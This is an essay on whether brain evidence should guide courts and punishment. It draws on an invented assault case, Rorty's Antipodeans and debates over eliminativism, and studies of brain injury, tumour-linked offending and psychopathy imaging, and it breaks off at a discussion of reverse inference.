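# Brain-Based Explanations of Behaviour in Law and Correction, and the Case for Keeping Talk of Beliefs and Intentions

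## Three ways to account for what a person did

Brain-based explanations of behaviour account for what people perceive, decide and do by the state of their nervous systems. Courts have heard them for decades. At the 1982 trial of John Hinckley Jr. for trying to assassinate President Reagan, the defence presented a scan to show that Hinckley's brain had shrunk. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, though it is unclear how much the scan influenced the verdict. Since about 2008, a steadily growing number of lawyers have tried to introduce brain evidence on whether an accused person is responsible for a crime, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Neuroscience* (2025), a chapter written for US judges.

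Some scientists draw a much larger conclusion from the same research. The biologist Richard Dawkins has written that a mechanistic view of the nervous system makes nonsense of responsibility, and Robert Sapolsky has defended a criminal justice system without blame. Bigenwald and Chambon (2019), in *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, quote both men and disagree. They argue that responsibility rests on social norms, and that a finding about the brain can change a norm only if people decide that it should.

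Two questions underlie this dispute. When should an account of someone's brain guide what courts, clinics and legislatures do to that person? And what would a society lose if such accounts replaced the ordinary one, in which people act on what they believe and want?

### An invented case

The following case is invented. Doyle is 44, runs the stockroom of a building supplier and has no criminal record. He falls from a ladder and injures both frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. He recovers well enough to go back to work, but within a few months he starts hitting people during arguments, first his brother-in-law, over a loan, and later a stranger in a queue. Neither goes to the police. A year after the fall, he quarrels with another driver over a parking space and breaks the man's jaw with one punch. Prosecutors charge him with assault. Doyle says he saw the driver reach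 for a knife. The police find no knife and establish that the driver was holding a phone. A scan that Doyle's lawyer orders after the arrest shows old scarring in both frontal lobes.

One can describe the punch by what Doyle felt: sudden fear when the driver's hand moved, heat in his face, and pain in his knuckles afterwards. This description uses the vocabulary of consciousness, the felt side of mental life.

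One can also describe the punch by what Doyle believed and intended. He believed that the driver was pulling a knife, wanted to avoid a stab wound, thought a punch would stop the attack, and meant to land one. Philosophers call such states intentional, which means that they are about something, not that they are formed on purpose. Doyle's belief was about a knife, so it was an intentional state even though there was no knife and he did not choose to form the belief. An intentional explanation accounts for conduct by the person's beliefs, desires, intentions and reasons. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical rule of folk psychology, which is that someone who wants X, and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, will tend to do Y, barring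 certain conditions. If X is avoiding a stab wound and Y is punching, the rule predicts what Doyle did.

A mechanistic explanation describes how parts of the nervous system acted on one another to produce the punch, without mentioning feelings or beliefs. Light from the driver's moving hand set off signals in Doyle's eyes. Neurons passed the signals on, each one sending a current down its length and releasing chemicals that made the next more or less likely to fire, until motor neurons made the muscles of his arm contract. A neurologist might add that the fall had damaged tissue that normally helps restrain such a response.

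The court wants that last step, and researchers can fill it in only roughly. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, collected 61 published cases of people who became aggressive after damage to one part of the brain. They traced each injury onto a standard atlas, then used scans of 1,000 healthy young adults to find which other regions are normally active together with the damaged spot. The injuries fell into two groups. In 14 cases, the damaged spots had links to the anterior cingulate cortex, and the pattern resembled that of injuries that reduce motivation. In the other 47, they had links to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the pattern matched networks involved in disinhibition. Doyle seems to belong to the larger group. But the links come from scans of healthy people, so they show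 what an injury in that place would usually disturb, and nobody has observed the disturbance in Doyle. The frontal lobe was damaged in only 23 of the 61 cases, and many people with frontal injuries never become aggressive. The average effect may be fairly small. *Neuroimaging and Neurocognitive Correlates of Aggression and Violence in Schizophrenia* cites the Vietnam Head Injury Study, in which people with purely frontal damage showed about 10% more aggressive and violent behaviour than people with other head injuries or none.

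### Dropping one vocabulary and keeping another

Someone who says of Doyle, "He thought it was a knife and hit first," credits him with a belief and an intention but says nothing about how anything felt. A society could conduct all its trials in sentences like this, giving up talk of consciousness but keeping talk of beliefs and intentions. A more radical society could give up both kinds of talk, and its judges would hear only about eyes, neurons and scar tissue.

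Philosophers have proposed the two steps separately, and an argument for one does not support the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Richard Rorty targeted sensations in 1965, while Paul Churchland targeted belief and related mental states in 1981. Rorty's argument came to involve an imagined society whose members report brain states instead of sensations. Both arguments belong to the history of eliminativism, the view that some class of mental states does not exist or that people should stop talking about it.

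The difference is large for a court because most serious crimes require mens rea, a mental state such as intention or knowledge. A court could stop referring to feelings and still try Doyle under more or less the present law, but it could not state the charge without referring to beliefs and intentions.

Bigenwald and Chambon complicate this a little. They hold that criminal responsibility requires both agency as a fact, which Doyle demonstrated by breaking a jaw, and the sense of agency, the experience of an action as one's own. A court can still apply their test without examining conscious experience, because they count it as enough that a person senses, experiences or reports being the author of the act. Doyle's statement that he hit the driver is such a report, and a court can treat it as the expression of a belief.

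A mechanistic account of behaviour need not replace the intentional one, though people commonly worry that it does. In *Neuroscientific challenges to free will and responsibility* (2006), Roskies discusses the philosopher Eddy Nahmias's suggestion that brain science unsettles people because they fear that the causes of behaviour bypass their mental life, so that their beliefs and choices have no effect. A brain scan does not establish that mental life is bypassed. Doyle's belief about the knife may itself be a state of his brain, in which case explaining his action by his neurons does not rule out explaining it by his belief.

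### What the instruments measure or do

Doyle's lawyer has a structural MRI scan, which is a picture of anatomy. As the National Academies explain for judges, a strong magnet lines up the nuclei of hydrogen atoms, mostly those in the body's water. A brief pulse knocks them out of line, and the scanner picks up the signal they give as they swing back. Tissues differ in how much water they hold, so the scan can distinguish soft tissues and reveal damage. It shows where Doyle's brain is scarred, but not what his brain was doing in the car park.

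Functional MRI (fMRI) uses the same kind of machine to track blood flow. Active neurons need oxygen, and over the next several seconds the vessels deliver oxygen-rich blood, which alters the magnetic signal. Researchers infer neural activity from this change. Each point in the image represents thousands or millions of neurons, and the researcher has to choose, somewhat arbitrarily, how big a change counts as activation. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity more directly, through electrodes on the scalp. It times the activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly, because any pattern at the scalp could have come from infinitely many arrangements of sources inside the head.

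Brain stimulation changes brain activity. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil beside the skull produces a rapidly changing magnetic field. The field drives a small current through a patch of brain about two centimetres across and disrupts its normal activity for a fraction of a second to a few minutes. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved TMS for depression that other treatments have not relieved. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places a lead inside the brain and connects it to a pulse generator, usually under the shoulder or in the abdomen. Its approved uses include Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders.

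### Five jobs for an account

People use accounts of conduct to explain an act, justify it, excuse the person who did it, predict what that person will do next, or guide treatment. A brain report on Doyle might serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another.

The report is at its best when explaining Doyle's behaviour. His belief that the man had a knife explains why he struck him at that moment. His head injury explains why, after reaching 44 without a record of violence, he now hits people regularly. The two explanations may be connected. Guala, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence and risk factors for incarceration for violence*, note that the mental effects of a head injury can make people more likely to perceive others as hostile. Psychologists call the habit of reading harmful intent into ambiguous acts hostile attribution bias. *The impact of self-control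 on aggressive behavior*, a 2025 paper about adolescents, links it with weak self-control. If something like this happened to Doyle, his injury helped produce the belief that led him to punch the man.

None of that justifies the punch. To justify an act is to show that it was permissible in the circumstances, as in the standard example of self-defence. Bigenwald and Chambon point out that such justifications concern circumstances outside the agent, which the law judges by asking what a reasonable person would have done. If the driver had been pulling a knife, the punch might have been lawful regardless of the scarring on Doyle's frontal lobes. The driver was holding a phone, so any argument for self-defence has to be about how the situation looked from where Doyle stood, and a brain scan is not evidence of that.

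An excuse concedes that the act was wrong and denies that the person deserves the full blame for it. On Bigenwald and Chambon's account, brain evidence can support an excuse because excuses concern a person's capacities. But it has to show the loss of a capacity that matters in law. Even if the scan fully explains why Doyle is quick to lash out, he might still have known that he was hitting a man and that he was not allowed to. The National Academies remind judges that neither a predisposition to commit crimes nor a very high statistical likelihood of committing one is generally a defence. They doubt that neuroscience will offer anything different in more than a very few cases.

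Predicting behaviour requires data about groups. Fazel, Lichtenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Risk of Violent Crime in Individuals with Epilepsy and Traumatic Brain Injury*, used national registers to follow 22,914 Swedes with a brain injury. After the injury, 8.8% of them had a conviction for violent crime, against 3.0% of people of the same age and sex without a brain injury. Family background explains some of that gap, but the injured still had about twice the odds of a conviction when compared with their uninjured siblings. More than nine in ten of the injured had no such conviction. Swedish courts convict people whatever their mental condition, so the figures include offenders whom another country would have acquitted as insane. Including them is not a flaw for prediction, because whether someone has an excuse is a separate matter from whether he will offend again.

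A fact can also predict violence without explaining or excusing it. Guala and colleagues traced 5,899 Australians who had gone to hospital with a head injury between the ages of 18 and 25, and found that 188 of them (3.19%) later went to prison for violence. Because everyone in the group had a head injury, having one could not distinguish the 188 from the rest. Their histories were much better predictors. People with a record of risky substance use before the injury went to prison for violence at about 17 times the rate of those without one, and people previously imprisoned for violence did so at nearly four times the rate of those who had not been. Before adjustment for other factors, men went to prison for violence at nearly four times the rate of women, but no court would accept being male as an excuse. Doyle, who is much older and had a clean record before his fall, would appear fairly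 low-risk on these measures. His behaviour since the fall suggests a higher risk, and it can be observed without a brain scan.

The gap between explaining and treating may be the widest. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (Burns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and estimated that about 29% of patients develop a diagnosable personality disorder because of the injury. The changes tend to last for years. The review found no trial, controlled or uncontrolled, of any medication for them. It did find a rehabilitation programme whose patients improved more than a comparison group, and a single patient who improved after 20 sessions of TMS. So a doctor who fully accepts that the fall changed Doyle has very little tested advice to give him. Deep brain stimulation, by contrast, helps many people with Parkinson's disease, although the National Academies acknowledge that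 exactly how it affects the brain remains unclear.

### Why states punish

If the court convicts Doyle, it will need a reason to punish him. There are four usual reasons, and each relies on a different use of an account of what he did.

Retribution is punishment justified by what the offender deserves, so it depends on whether he has an excuse. Restraint keeps a dangerous person away from others, so it depends on predicting what he will do. Reform, for someone like Doyle, depends on treatment, and there is currently very little to offer him. These reasons can conflict in a single case. An injury that lowers what Doyle deserves may also make him likely to hit someone else, in which case the scan supports a shorter sentence as retribution and a longer one as restraint.

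The remaining reason, deterrence, is to discourage crime by threatening a penalty. Roskies mentions a proposal to base criminal proceedings on deterrence instead of retribution, as a possible improvement if people come to see the mind as a mechanism. This is an odd choice for anyone who also hopes to stop talking about beliefs, because in the ordinary account a threat works on people because they believe the penalty will follow and want to avoid it. A legislature that no longer spoke of beliefs would need another way to explain why its threat stopped one driver from throwing a punch but did not stop Doyle.

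## Whether a report of a brain state can justify a perception or an act

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty imagines a society whose members routinely report on their neurons but have never stopped speaking of beliefs. They live on a planet on the far side of the galaxy, where neurology and biochemistry made breakthroughs before any other science. Philosophers visiting from Earth call them Antipodeans. They build houses and bombs and write poems and computer programs, but they do not know that they have minds. They can match every sentence they form with an easily identified neural state, and much of their conversation is about their nerves. When a baby heads for a hot stove, his mother cries out that he will stimulate his C-fibres, which are nerve fibres that carry signals from burns and other injuries.

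### The mastodon and the milk bottles

An Antipodean who has misidentified an animal can explain the correction in ordinary terms by saying that it looked like an elephant, but elephants do not live on this continent, so it must be a mastodon. In the same situation, she can say that she had G-412 together with F-11, but then had S-147, and so realised that it must be a mastodon. Antipodeans also explain acts this way, as when one says, "I was suddenly in state S-296, so I put out the milk bottles."

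These people have kept ordinary psychology, and they speak constantly of believing, wanting and intending. They understand that people have beliefs and desires about things such as mastodons and milk bottles. They lack only the idea that believing and wanting are mental states, different in kind from having a cold. They also treat one another as persons. They credit their pets and robots with beliefs and wants, but when they say "we" they mean only their own species. Their philosophers try to reconcile conflicting moral intuitions, and their religion promises that good people will go to a place above the heavens and the wicked to a cave under the ground.

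Rorty does not describe the Antipodeans' courts or propose a programme for correcting offenders. Lilla (1984), discussing the book, observes that the Antipodeans' physicalism does not take away their dignity. They report their neural states but also believe in wickedness, so their example does not support asking judges to stop blaming people and consult scanners.

### Demons, tables and pains

The story grew out of an earlier argument that people could stop talking about sensations. Rorty (1965), in *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories*, imagined a tribe that blames each illness on its own kind of demon. After eating sacred mushrooms, the tribe's witch-doctors see a blue demon with a long nose beside people with epilepsy and a fat red one beside people with pneumonia. They know that the red demon dislikes a certain mould, which they give to pneumonia patients. A visitor might tell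 them that germs cause pneumonia and that the mushrooms cause hallucinations. A witch-doctor could reply that the visitor has shown only that demons turn up wherever germs do, and the tribe's predictions may all have been correct. Rorty thinks the visitor's only good answer left is that both the illnesses and the sightings are simpler to explain without demons.

Rorty suggested that talk of sensations might be replaced in the same way. "I'm in pain" helps to explain why someone winces, and it is also a report. If brain science came to explain the wincing better, and could tell people that they had been reporting a brain process all along, scientists could ask them to say "My G-fibers are firing" instead. Rorty did not expect this to happen, because he thought only a fanatical materialist would put up with the inconvenience. He claimed only that people could make the change and still describe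 and predict everything they can now. He left thoughts out of the argument because they would raise many separate problems.

Part of Rorty's 1965 paper concerns whether others can overrule a person's report of his own pain. In one example, set in a future with an excellent theory of the brain, a man called Jones burns himself while wearing an encephalograph (an EEG machine). He behaves as if he were in pain, and the device registers the process that accompanies pain in everyone else, but he sincerely thinks he feels none. The philosopher Kurt Baier had argued that nobody can be mistaken about his own pain. Rorty replies that nobody could tell whether Jones has misjudged his sensation or does not know how to use the word "pain", and that his neighbours would sooner doubt his grasp of the word than give up the theory, though they might not if there were many people like him. Rorty also imagines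 children who learn the word from portable machines that murmur "pain" in their ears whenever the right brain process occurs. Others could later use a reading to overrule such a person's sincere report.

A prosecutor with a scanner might likewise want to tell Doyle that he never really believed the driver had a knife. The argument about Jones doesn't support that claim, because it applies only to sensations, and a belief about a knife is not a sensation.

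Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, argued that Rorty's 1965 position is incoherent. They placed it between two clearer ones. Reductive materialists think that sensations exist and are brain processes, while strong eliminativists think that there are no sensations, just as there are no unicorns. Rorty wanted to say that what people call sensations are brain processes and that future science may deny that there are sensations, yet that people who have reported pains have not been making factual mistakes.

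Their first complaint is that Rorty's own test implies that sensations exist, just as tables do. Rorty held that people could in principle replace talk of tables with talk of molecules. He explained that we still say tables exist because dropping the word "table" would be extremely inconvenient, whereas dropping "demon" is easy. But he admitted that dropping "sensation" would also be extremely inconvenient.

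The other complaint is about false beliefs. If a future scientist says truly that there are no sensations, it is hard to see how someone who now says "I'm in pain" can be right. Perhaps the speaker means only that something hurts, and leaves open what sort of thing it is. The statement can then be true, but Lycan and Pappas point out that this makes the view ordinary reductive materialism. If the scientist means that nothing hurts, however one understands hurting, the speaker is wrong and the view is strong eliminativism.

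These objections are hard to answer, but they count less against the story of the Antipodeans. By 1979 Rorty had given up the position himself. In a line that opens *After Metaphysics*, he calls the reductive and eliminative versions "merely awkward attempts" to put into jargon our natural reaction to meeting the Antipodeans, and he recommends abandoning both. The story requires only that people could live well without the concept of pain, not that pains are unreal.

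### Whether a neural term can carry the awfulness of pain

Someone might grant that the clinical-sounding term "C-fibre stimulation" picks out the right event but object that it omits the badness of pain, which is why anyone cares about pain. In Rorty's story, an Antipodean who is asked what stimulated C-fibres feel like does not quite follow the notion of a feeling, but replies that they are, of course, terrible things to have. The mother at the stove is likewise using the term to warn, not to make a scientific observation. Antipodeans also use it to complain and ask for help, and a term with those uses conveys that the thing is bad.

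The reply has a weakness, because if "C-fibre stimulation" does everything that "pain" does, the Antipodeans may simply have our concept under another name. In a remark that *After Metaphysics* also quotes, Wittgenstein considered people who could see one another's nervous systems working and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. He thought they would not have our concept of pain, "although maybe a related one", and that their life would look quite different from ours. The reply will also not convince someone who thinks that pain is awful because of how it feels, and not because of how people use a word. Rorty stipulates that the Antipodeans manage without the idea, which cannot show that they have left nothing out.

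A milder reform would change the vocabulary of consciousness without treating experience as unreal. Brian Tomasik proposes one in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014). He argues that the word "consciousness" covers many different things and carries too much philosophical baggage, rather like *élan vital*, the force that people once invoked to explain life. He would replace it with more precise terms, such as "globally available" for information in humans that has reached the parts of the brain responsible for high-level thinking, speech, action and memory. Similarly, he would describe insects' nervous systems and behaviour rather than answer yes or no to whether they feel pain.

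Tomasik thinks that, in principle, the new vocabulary would lose nothing of ethical importance, because brain activity and people's own reports would still reveal who was suffering. He still recommends combining it with more intuitive understandings of consciousness, to avoid mistakes when applying it to moral questions. That seems sensible in a case like Doyle's. It is clearer to ask whether the shape of the phone was globally available to Doyle before he swung than whether he was conscious of it, and an expert could at least say what evidence would bear on the first question. But a judge who wants to know how much the driver suffered will probably still imagine what a broken jaw feels like.

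### Causes and reasons

The most serious difficulty for the Antipodeans is that the word "so" can introduce either an effect or a conclusion. It introduces an effect in "The bottle fell, so it broke", and a conclusion in "Elephants don't live here, so it must be a mastodon", where the first clause is a reason to accept the second. "I was in S-296, so I put out the milk bottles" seems to give a reason for the act, but it may only state a cause.

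Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that to say someone knows something is to place that person's state in "the logical space of reasons", rather than to describe it empirically. In this space, people justify what they say and can answer challenges to it. John McDowell built on this idea in *Mind and World* (1994). *Spin Control* (Byrne 1996) explains that, for McDowell, a brute impact from outside can exempt a person from blame for a belief but cannot be a reason for it. McDowell gives the example of a tornado that drops someone in a place from which the authorities have banished her. She cannot be held responsible for being there, but being blown there does not give her permission to be there.

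Applied to neural reports, the objection has four steps:

1. To justify a belief is to offer something that counts in favour of its being true. To justify an act is to offer something that counts in favour of doing it.
2. Whether one thing counts in favour of another depends on what they are about. "Elephants don't live here" counts against "That is an elephant" because of what the two sentences mean.
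3. A neural event, described purely as a neural event, is not about anything. It is a link in a causal chain, and such chains lead to false beliefs and bad acts as well as to true beliefs and good acts.
4. Citing the event therefore explains how the belief or act came about, and leaves open whether it was right.

McDowell's own argument is about beliefs, and extending it to acts assumes that reasons for acting work the same way. He also requires that people be able to state their reasons, at least minimally. Byrne shows that someone who judges that a thing is square can meet this requirement just by saying, "Because it looks square."

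### Brain states as instrument readings

A defender of the Antipodeans can compare brain states to thermometer readings. The height of a column of mercury is only a physical state, but a nurse who reads it has an excellent reason to believe that a patient has a fever, because people have established that mercury rises with temperature and she knows this. A community could treat brain states in the same way.

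Sellars supplies much of this reply. He set two conditions for an observation such as "This is green" to have authority. Other people must be able to infer from the remark that something green is there, which makes it reasonable for the community to approve such remarks. The speaker must also know that remarks of this kind are reliable signs of green things. A thermometer fails the second condition because it cannot know that its readings are reliable signs of temperature. An Antipodean could meet both, because she and her listeners know which brain states accompany which circumstances.

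According to Byrne, McDowell similarly concedes that someone who had mastered the right theory of experience could believe that something is square for the reason that her experience has a certain content. McDowell complains that ordinary people have no such theory, but ordinary Antipodeans do. Byrne goes further and asks what would be so bad about having no reasons for our perceptual beliefs, only reliable causes, which he calls "schmeasons". The practical problem for a court would be that, even if a witness's belief had a reliable cause, the jury could not tell this witness from one who was guessing unless someone knew that the cause was reliable.

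How well the reply works for perceptions depends on what the brain state accompanies. If a state called M-9 hardly ever occurs unless a mastodon is nearby, then "I had M-9" is good evidence of a mastodon, just as a high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever. But Rorty's Antipodeans match their states to sentences, and S-147 presumably accompanies "Elephants don't live on this continent". Suppose another state accompanies "Elephants bring bad luck" and happens to make people conclude that they are looking at a mastodon. Both states would cause the conclusion, but only S-147 would accompany a reason for it, and a listener could not tell which state did so without knowing the sentences. In Rorty's example, then, "S-147" is an abbreviation for the claim about elephants, and that claim justifies the conclusion.

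Acts are harder to justify with a brain reading than perceptions are, because a reading is evidence that something is so, which doesn't settle what to do about it. If S-296 occurs only on the night before a milk delivery, it gives the Antipodean a reason to believe that milk is coming tomorrow, but she also has to want milk to have a reason to put out bottles. If S-296 instead reliably makes people put out milk bottles, it explains her act without justifying it. A brain state could just as reliably make someone wash his hands forty times an hour without giving him a good reason to do so.

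Some bodily states do give people reasons to act. A diabetic who eats a biscuit because her glucose meter shows a low reading acts sensibly, and "My C-fibres were firing" is a good reason for pulling a hand off a stove. In both cases the act deals with the state itself, which people already regard as bad. Rorty's example differs in that he never suggests that putting out milk bottles remedies S-296.

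The Antipodeans could also agree to accept S-296 as a reason, much as runners accept the sound of a starting pistol as a reason to run. Sellars gives the community a part in deciding which reports have authority. But he writes of behaviour that it is *reasonable* for a community to sanction and support, so the agreement needs a purpose. Runners accept the pistol because they want a fair race. The Antipodeans' agreement would need a similar explanation, presumably one that mentions what they want.

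### "Why did you hit him?"

When the police put this question to Doyle, he could answer "I saw a knife" or "My threat circuits fired."

Doyle's answer, "I saw a knife", is false because the driver was holding a phone, but it is still the right kind of answer. If it had been true, it would have counted in favour of hitting the driver, and the police can investigate it by searching for a knife, finding out how far away the driver was standing, and asking whether Doyle could have got back into his car. When no knife turns up, Doyle can retreat to "It looked like a knife", and the question is then how good a look he had.

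"My threat circuits fired" may well be true, although Doyle's scan cannot confirm it. It could have been just as true if he had hit a man holding a sandwich. The statement gives the police nothing to look for except more facts about Doyle. Much of its appeal as an answer comes from the word "threat", which describes the circuits by what they respond to. If Doyle named a brain region instead, his answer would not refer to the driver or to any danger.

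Doyle could argue that the circuits fired and that their firing is a good guide to whether someone is about to stab him. This would be a real argument, but he is badly placed to make it. He has hit two other people during arguments since his fall, which suggests that the circuits now fire too easily. His lawyer also wants to use the scan to show that the injury changed how his brain works. The more convincingly the lawyer shows this, the less reason anyone has to treat the firing as evidence of a knife. The injury might help to excuse Doyle, depending on what the law requires, but it undermines the claim that he had good grounds for his belief.

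If Doyle's circuits were healthy and identified knives correctly 99 times out of 100, he would have had a strong reason to believe that the driver was armed. To complete his defence, he would still have to argue that a person facing a knife may punch the man holding it, and that Doyle could not safely have backed away.

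## Testing what a brain finding shows about one person

Doyle could treat his threat circuits as a guide to danger only if someone had established that they were one. A court needs the same kind of assurance when an expert describes an accused person's brain. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Is the finding reliable, so that a second scan or another laboratory would give the same result?
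2. Does the brain feature cause the conduct, or does it only accompany it?
3. Does a result that researchers found in a group hold for this person?
4. Does the finding add anything to what the person's behaviour already shows?

Not every decision requires answers to all four questions. A parole board that only wants a forecast can skip the second, but a lawyer who wants to argue that a client's brain caused his conduct must answer it.

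### A tumour that grew back

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old Virginia schoolteacher with no history of sexual interest in children. He had begun collecting pornography, some of it showing children and adolescents, and had made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him of child molestation. Shortly before sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache. *From Neuroscience to Law* recounts that he had trouble with his balance, propositioned the nurses, said he feared he would rape his landlady, and seemed not to care that he had wet himself. An MRI showed a tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eye. The tumour was the size of an egg, according to The Hook's *Pedophile fix*.

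Surgeons removed the tumour, and he regained control of his body and his behaviour. He completed a Sexaholics Anonymous programme and eventually went home to his family. About a year later the headaches returned and he began secretly collecting pornography again. A new scan showed the tumour had regrown. Surgeons operated again, and the symptoms went away.

This case does well on all four questions. Nobody disputes that the tumour existed. The timing is evidence that it caused the behaviour, which stopped when doctors removed the tumour, returned when it regrew, and stopped again when they removed it a second time. Fear of prison or the treatment programme might explain why he stopped the first time, but neither explains why he started again when the tumour had regrown. The evidence comes from this man himself, so nobody has to extrapolate from a group. The scan also added a great deal to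 what his behaviour showed, because it revealed a tumour that doctors could remove and gave them a reason to scan him again when his head began to hurt.

The case surprised other doctors. Patrick Kelly, who chaired neurosurgery at New York University Medical Center, told CBS News that he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but never turn someone into a paedophile. His experience shows that such cases are rare, but the tumour may still have made the difference in this one.

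It is less clear what the tumour changed. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which sexual behaviour towards children followed a neurological illness or injury. Joyal argues that such cases look more like general impulsivity or hypersexuality than a new sexual interest in children. The schoolteacher fits that description fairly well, since he also propositioned adult women. He might never have molested his stepdaughter without the tumour, even if it did not give him a desire for children.

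### Why injuries are better evidence of causes

Suppose a researcher scans 100 prisoners and 100 other people and finds that a brain region is smaller in the prisoners. The small region might have led to the crimes. A life of drinking, fighting and imprisonment might have shrunk the region. Or something else, such as childhood abuse, might have caused both the difference and the crimes. A single round of scans cannot distinguish these possibilities.

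A lesion, an area of damaged tissue, is better evidence because its timing is often known. When a stroke or a fall damages an adult's brain, the person's earlier life provides a comparison, and any later change in conduct cannot have caused the damage. Doctors can rarely remove the cause, as the schoolteacher's surgeons did.

Collections of cases are seriously limited, however, because doctors publish a case when something strange has happened. Miller and colleagues' mapping of 61 aggressive patients can show where damage lies in people who became aggressive, but not how many people with the same damage remained calm. Estimating that requires following everyone with an injury, as Fazel and colleagues did with the Swedish registers. Their comparison of injured people with uninjured siblings is probably better evidence than any number of striking cases that head injury in general raises the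 risk of violence, though it does not show which injuries do.

Recent lesion research has also moved away from the idea that a single spot controls bad behaviour. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* found 19 cases of the acquired kind that met its criteria, with damage in places as far apart as the right frontal lobe and the brainstem. *Acquired Pedophilia*, a set of guidelines from an international expert panel, adds the hippocampus, the amygdala and several other structures. The guidelines describe the mechanism as unknown but mention a recent suggestion that all these injuries fall within one network, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex and regions along the midline at the back of the brain. A shared network would explain how damage in different places can have similar effects. It would also make the evidence easier to misuse, because the larger the network,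 the more law-abiding people have an injury somewhere inside it.

The same injury can also affect two people differently. Davis (2018), in *Efficient causation and neuroscientific explanations of criminal acts*, points out that the brain has spare capacity and can reorganise itself, so a stroke patient may keep an ability after the tissue that supported it has died. Davis concludes that nobody can identify a single causal chain in the brain that leads to a given outcome. That may be right, but a court rarely needs the whole chain. The schoolteacher's doctors had excellent evidence that removing his tumour would help, even though they could not trace how it led to his conduct.

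### Imaging the psychopathic brain

Psychopathy is a much weaker case. The term covers a deceitful manner, callousness, a reckless way of life and repeated crimes of various kinds. Clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which they score out of 40 after an interview and a review of the person's history. A score of 30 or more counts as psychopathy.

Several theories trace psychopathy to the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes, where the two halves of the brain face each other. The idea is reasonable because this area is involved in emotion, decisions and understanding other people, and patients with damage to its lower part perform like psychopathic people on some laboratory tasks. But few patients with such damage develop the full set of psychopathic traits.

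In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024), Deming, Griffiths and colleagues collected 101 MRI studies of adults that could have detected a link between psychopathy and the medial frontal cortex. Of the 1,573 statistical tests reported in these studies, 85.4% showed no statistically significant relationship. The proportion was similar for brain activity (85.9%) and grey matter structure (83.3%).

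A small study can easily miss a real effect, so a null result does not prove that there is none. To check whether small samples explained the null results, Deming and colleagues compared studies of different sizes. For activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area implicated in most of the aggression cases that Miller and colleagues mapped, the smallest third of the studies averaged 22 participants, and 93.6% of their tests were null. The largest third averaged 123 participants and found effects somewhat more often, but 81.7% of their tests were still null.

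The significant results also disagreed with one another. Of 455 tests of activity in this region, 34 linked psychopathy to lower activity, 15 linked it to higher activity and 406 were null. If there were no relationship, about 5% of the tests, or 23, would still be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The actual number was 49, so there may be a real effect, but it is not consistent enough for an expert to recognise a psychopath from one man's scan. The locations were also scattered. Researchers reported 14 peaks of reduced activity in this region that went with higher overall psychopathy scores, but only four lay mostly inside it.

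If psychopathic people behave differently from other people, their brains presumably differ in some way too. The review undermines only the more specific claim that researchers have found this difference in the medial frontal cortex.

A judge who relied on summaries of the research would probably never learn how often the studies found no effect. An article in Nautilus reports that across 45 reviews of psychopathy imaging, an average of only 8.99% of the reported effects were null, whereas the true figure for structural MRI studies was about 70%. In reviews aimed at forensic practitioners and courts, 5.39% of the reported effects were null. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* found that 67.25% of structural results were still null after it excluded exploratory studies of regions that no theory mentions. Reviewers may have had good reason to ignore those studies, but that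 explains little of the gap.

### The sentencing of Brian Dugan

In 2009 an Illinois jury heard this kind of evidence in a capital case. Brian Dugan, already serving life sentences for two other murders, had pleaded guilty to the 1983 kidnapping, rape and murder of ten-year-old Jeanine Nicarico. The jury only had to choose between death and life in prison. Pacific Standard's *A Mind of Crime* describes how the defence called Kent Kiehl, a neuroscientist who had scanned about a thousand prisoners, to argue that Dugan was a psychopath whose brain did not work normally.

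Kiehl had interviewed Dugan, scored him at 37 out of 40 on the checklist and scanned him that September. In court, Kiehl projected a diagram of a brain with X's on the areas where Dugan had unusually little grey matter. The prosecutor argued that colour-coded pictures of Dugan's brain activity would confuse or mislead the jury, and the judge excluded them, so the jurors never saw an image of his brain.

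Much of the dispute was about what a scan from 2009 could show about Dugan in 1983. Jonathan Brodie, a psychiatrist for the prosecution, testified that it could not show his state of mind then. Kiehl accepted that he could not see how the brain had looked in 1983. But he had found that younger inmates' brains looked the same as older inmates', and he inferred that Dugan's had probably looked this way since he was about five. This is weak support for a claim about one man, because comparing prisoners of different ages doesn't show how any one of them changed. Stanford Law School's *Neuroscience and Sentencing* (2009) also raises the possibility that living as a psychopath and spending most of 26 years in prison produced the abnormalities.

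The scan also added little to what the jury already knew. Kiehl had diagnosed psychopathy from the interview and Dugan's history, which included three murders. A normal scan would hardly have persuaded anyone that Dugan was not callous. The jurors asked to reread the testimony of Kiehl and the other defence psychiatrists. They first signed a verdict form with ten votes for death and two for life, then asked for more time, and returned the next day with a unanimous vote for death.

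### Reading a state of mind from brain activity

Experts sometimes use brain activity to identify a particular mental state. Most fMRI experiments produce a known mental state and look for the activity that accompanies it. For instance, a researcher frightens people and records which regions become active. Neuroscientists use the term reverse inference for reasoning in the opposite direction, such as concluding that a person was afraid because one of those regions was active.

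Bayes' rule shows how far such an inference can go:

P(fear given activity) = P(activity given fear) × P(fear) ÷ P(activity)

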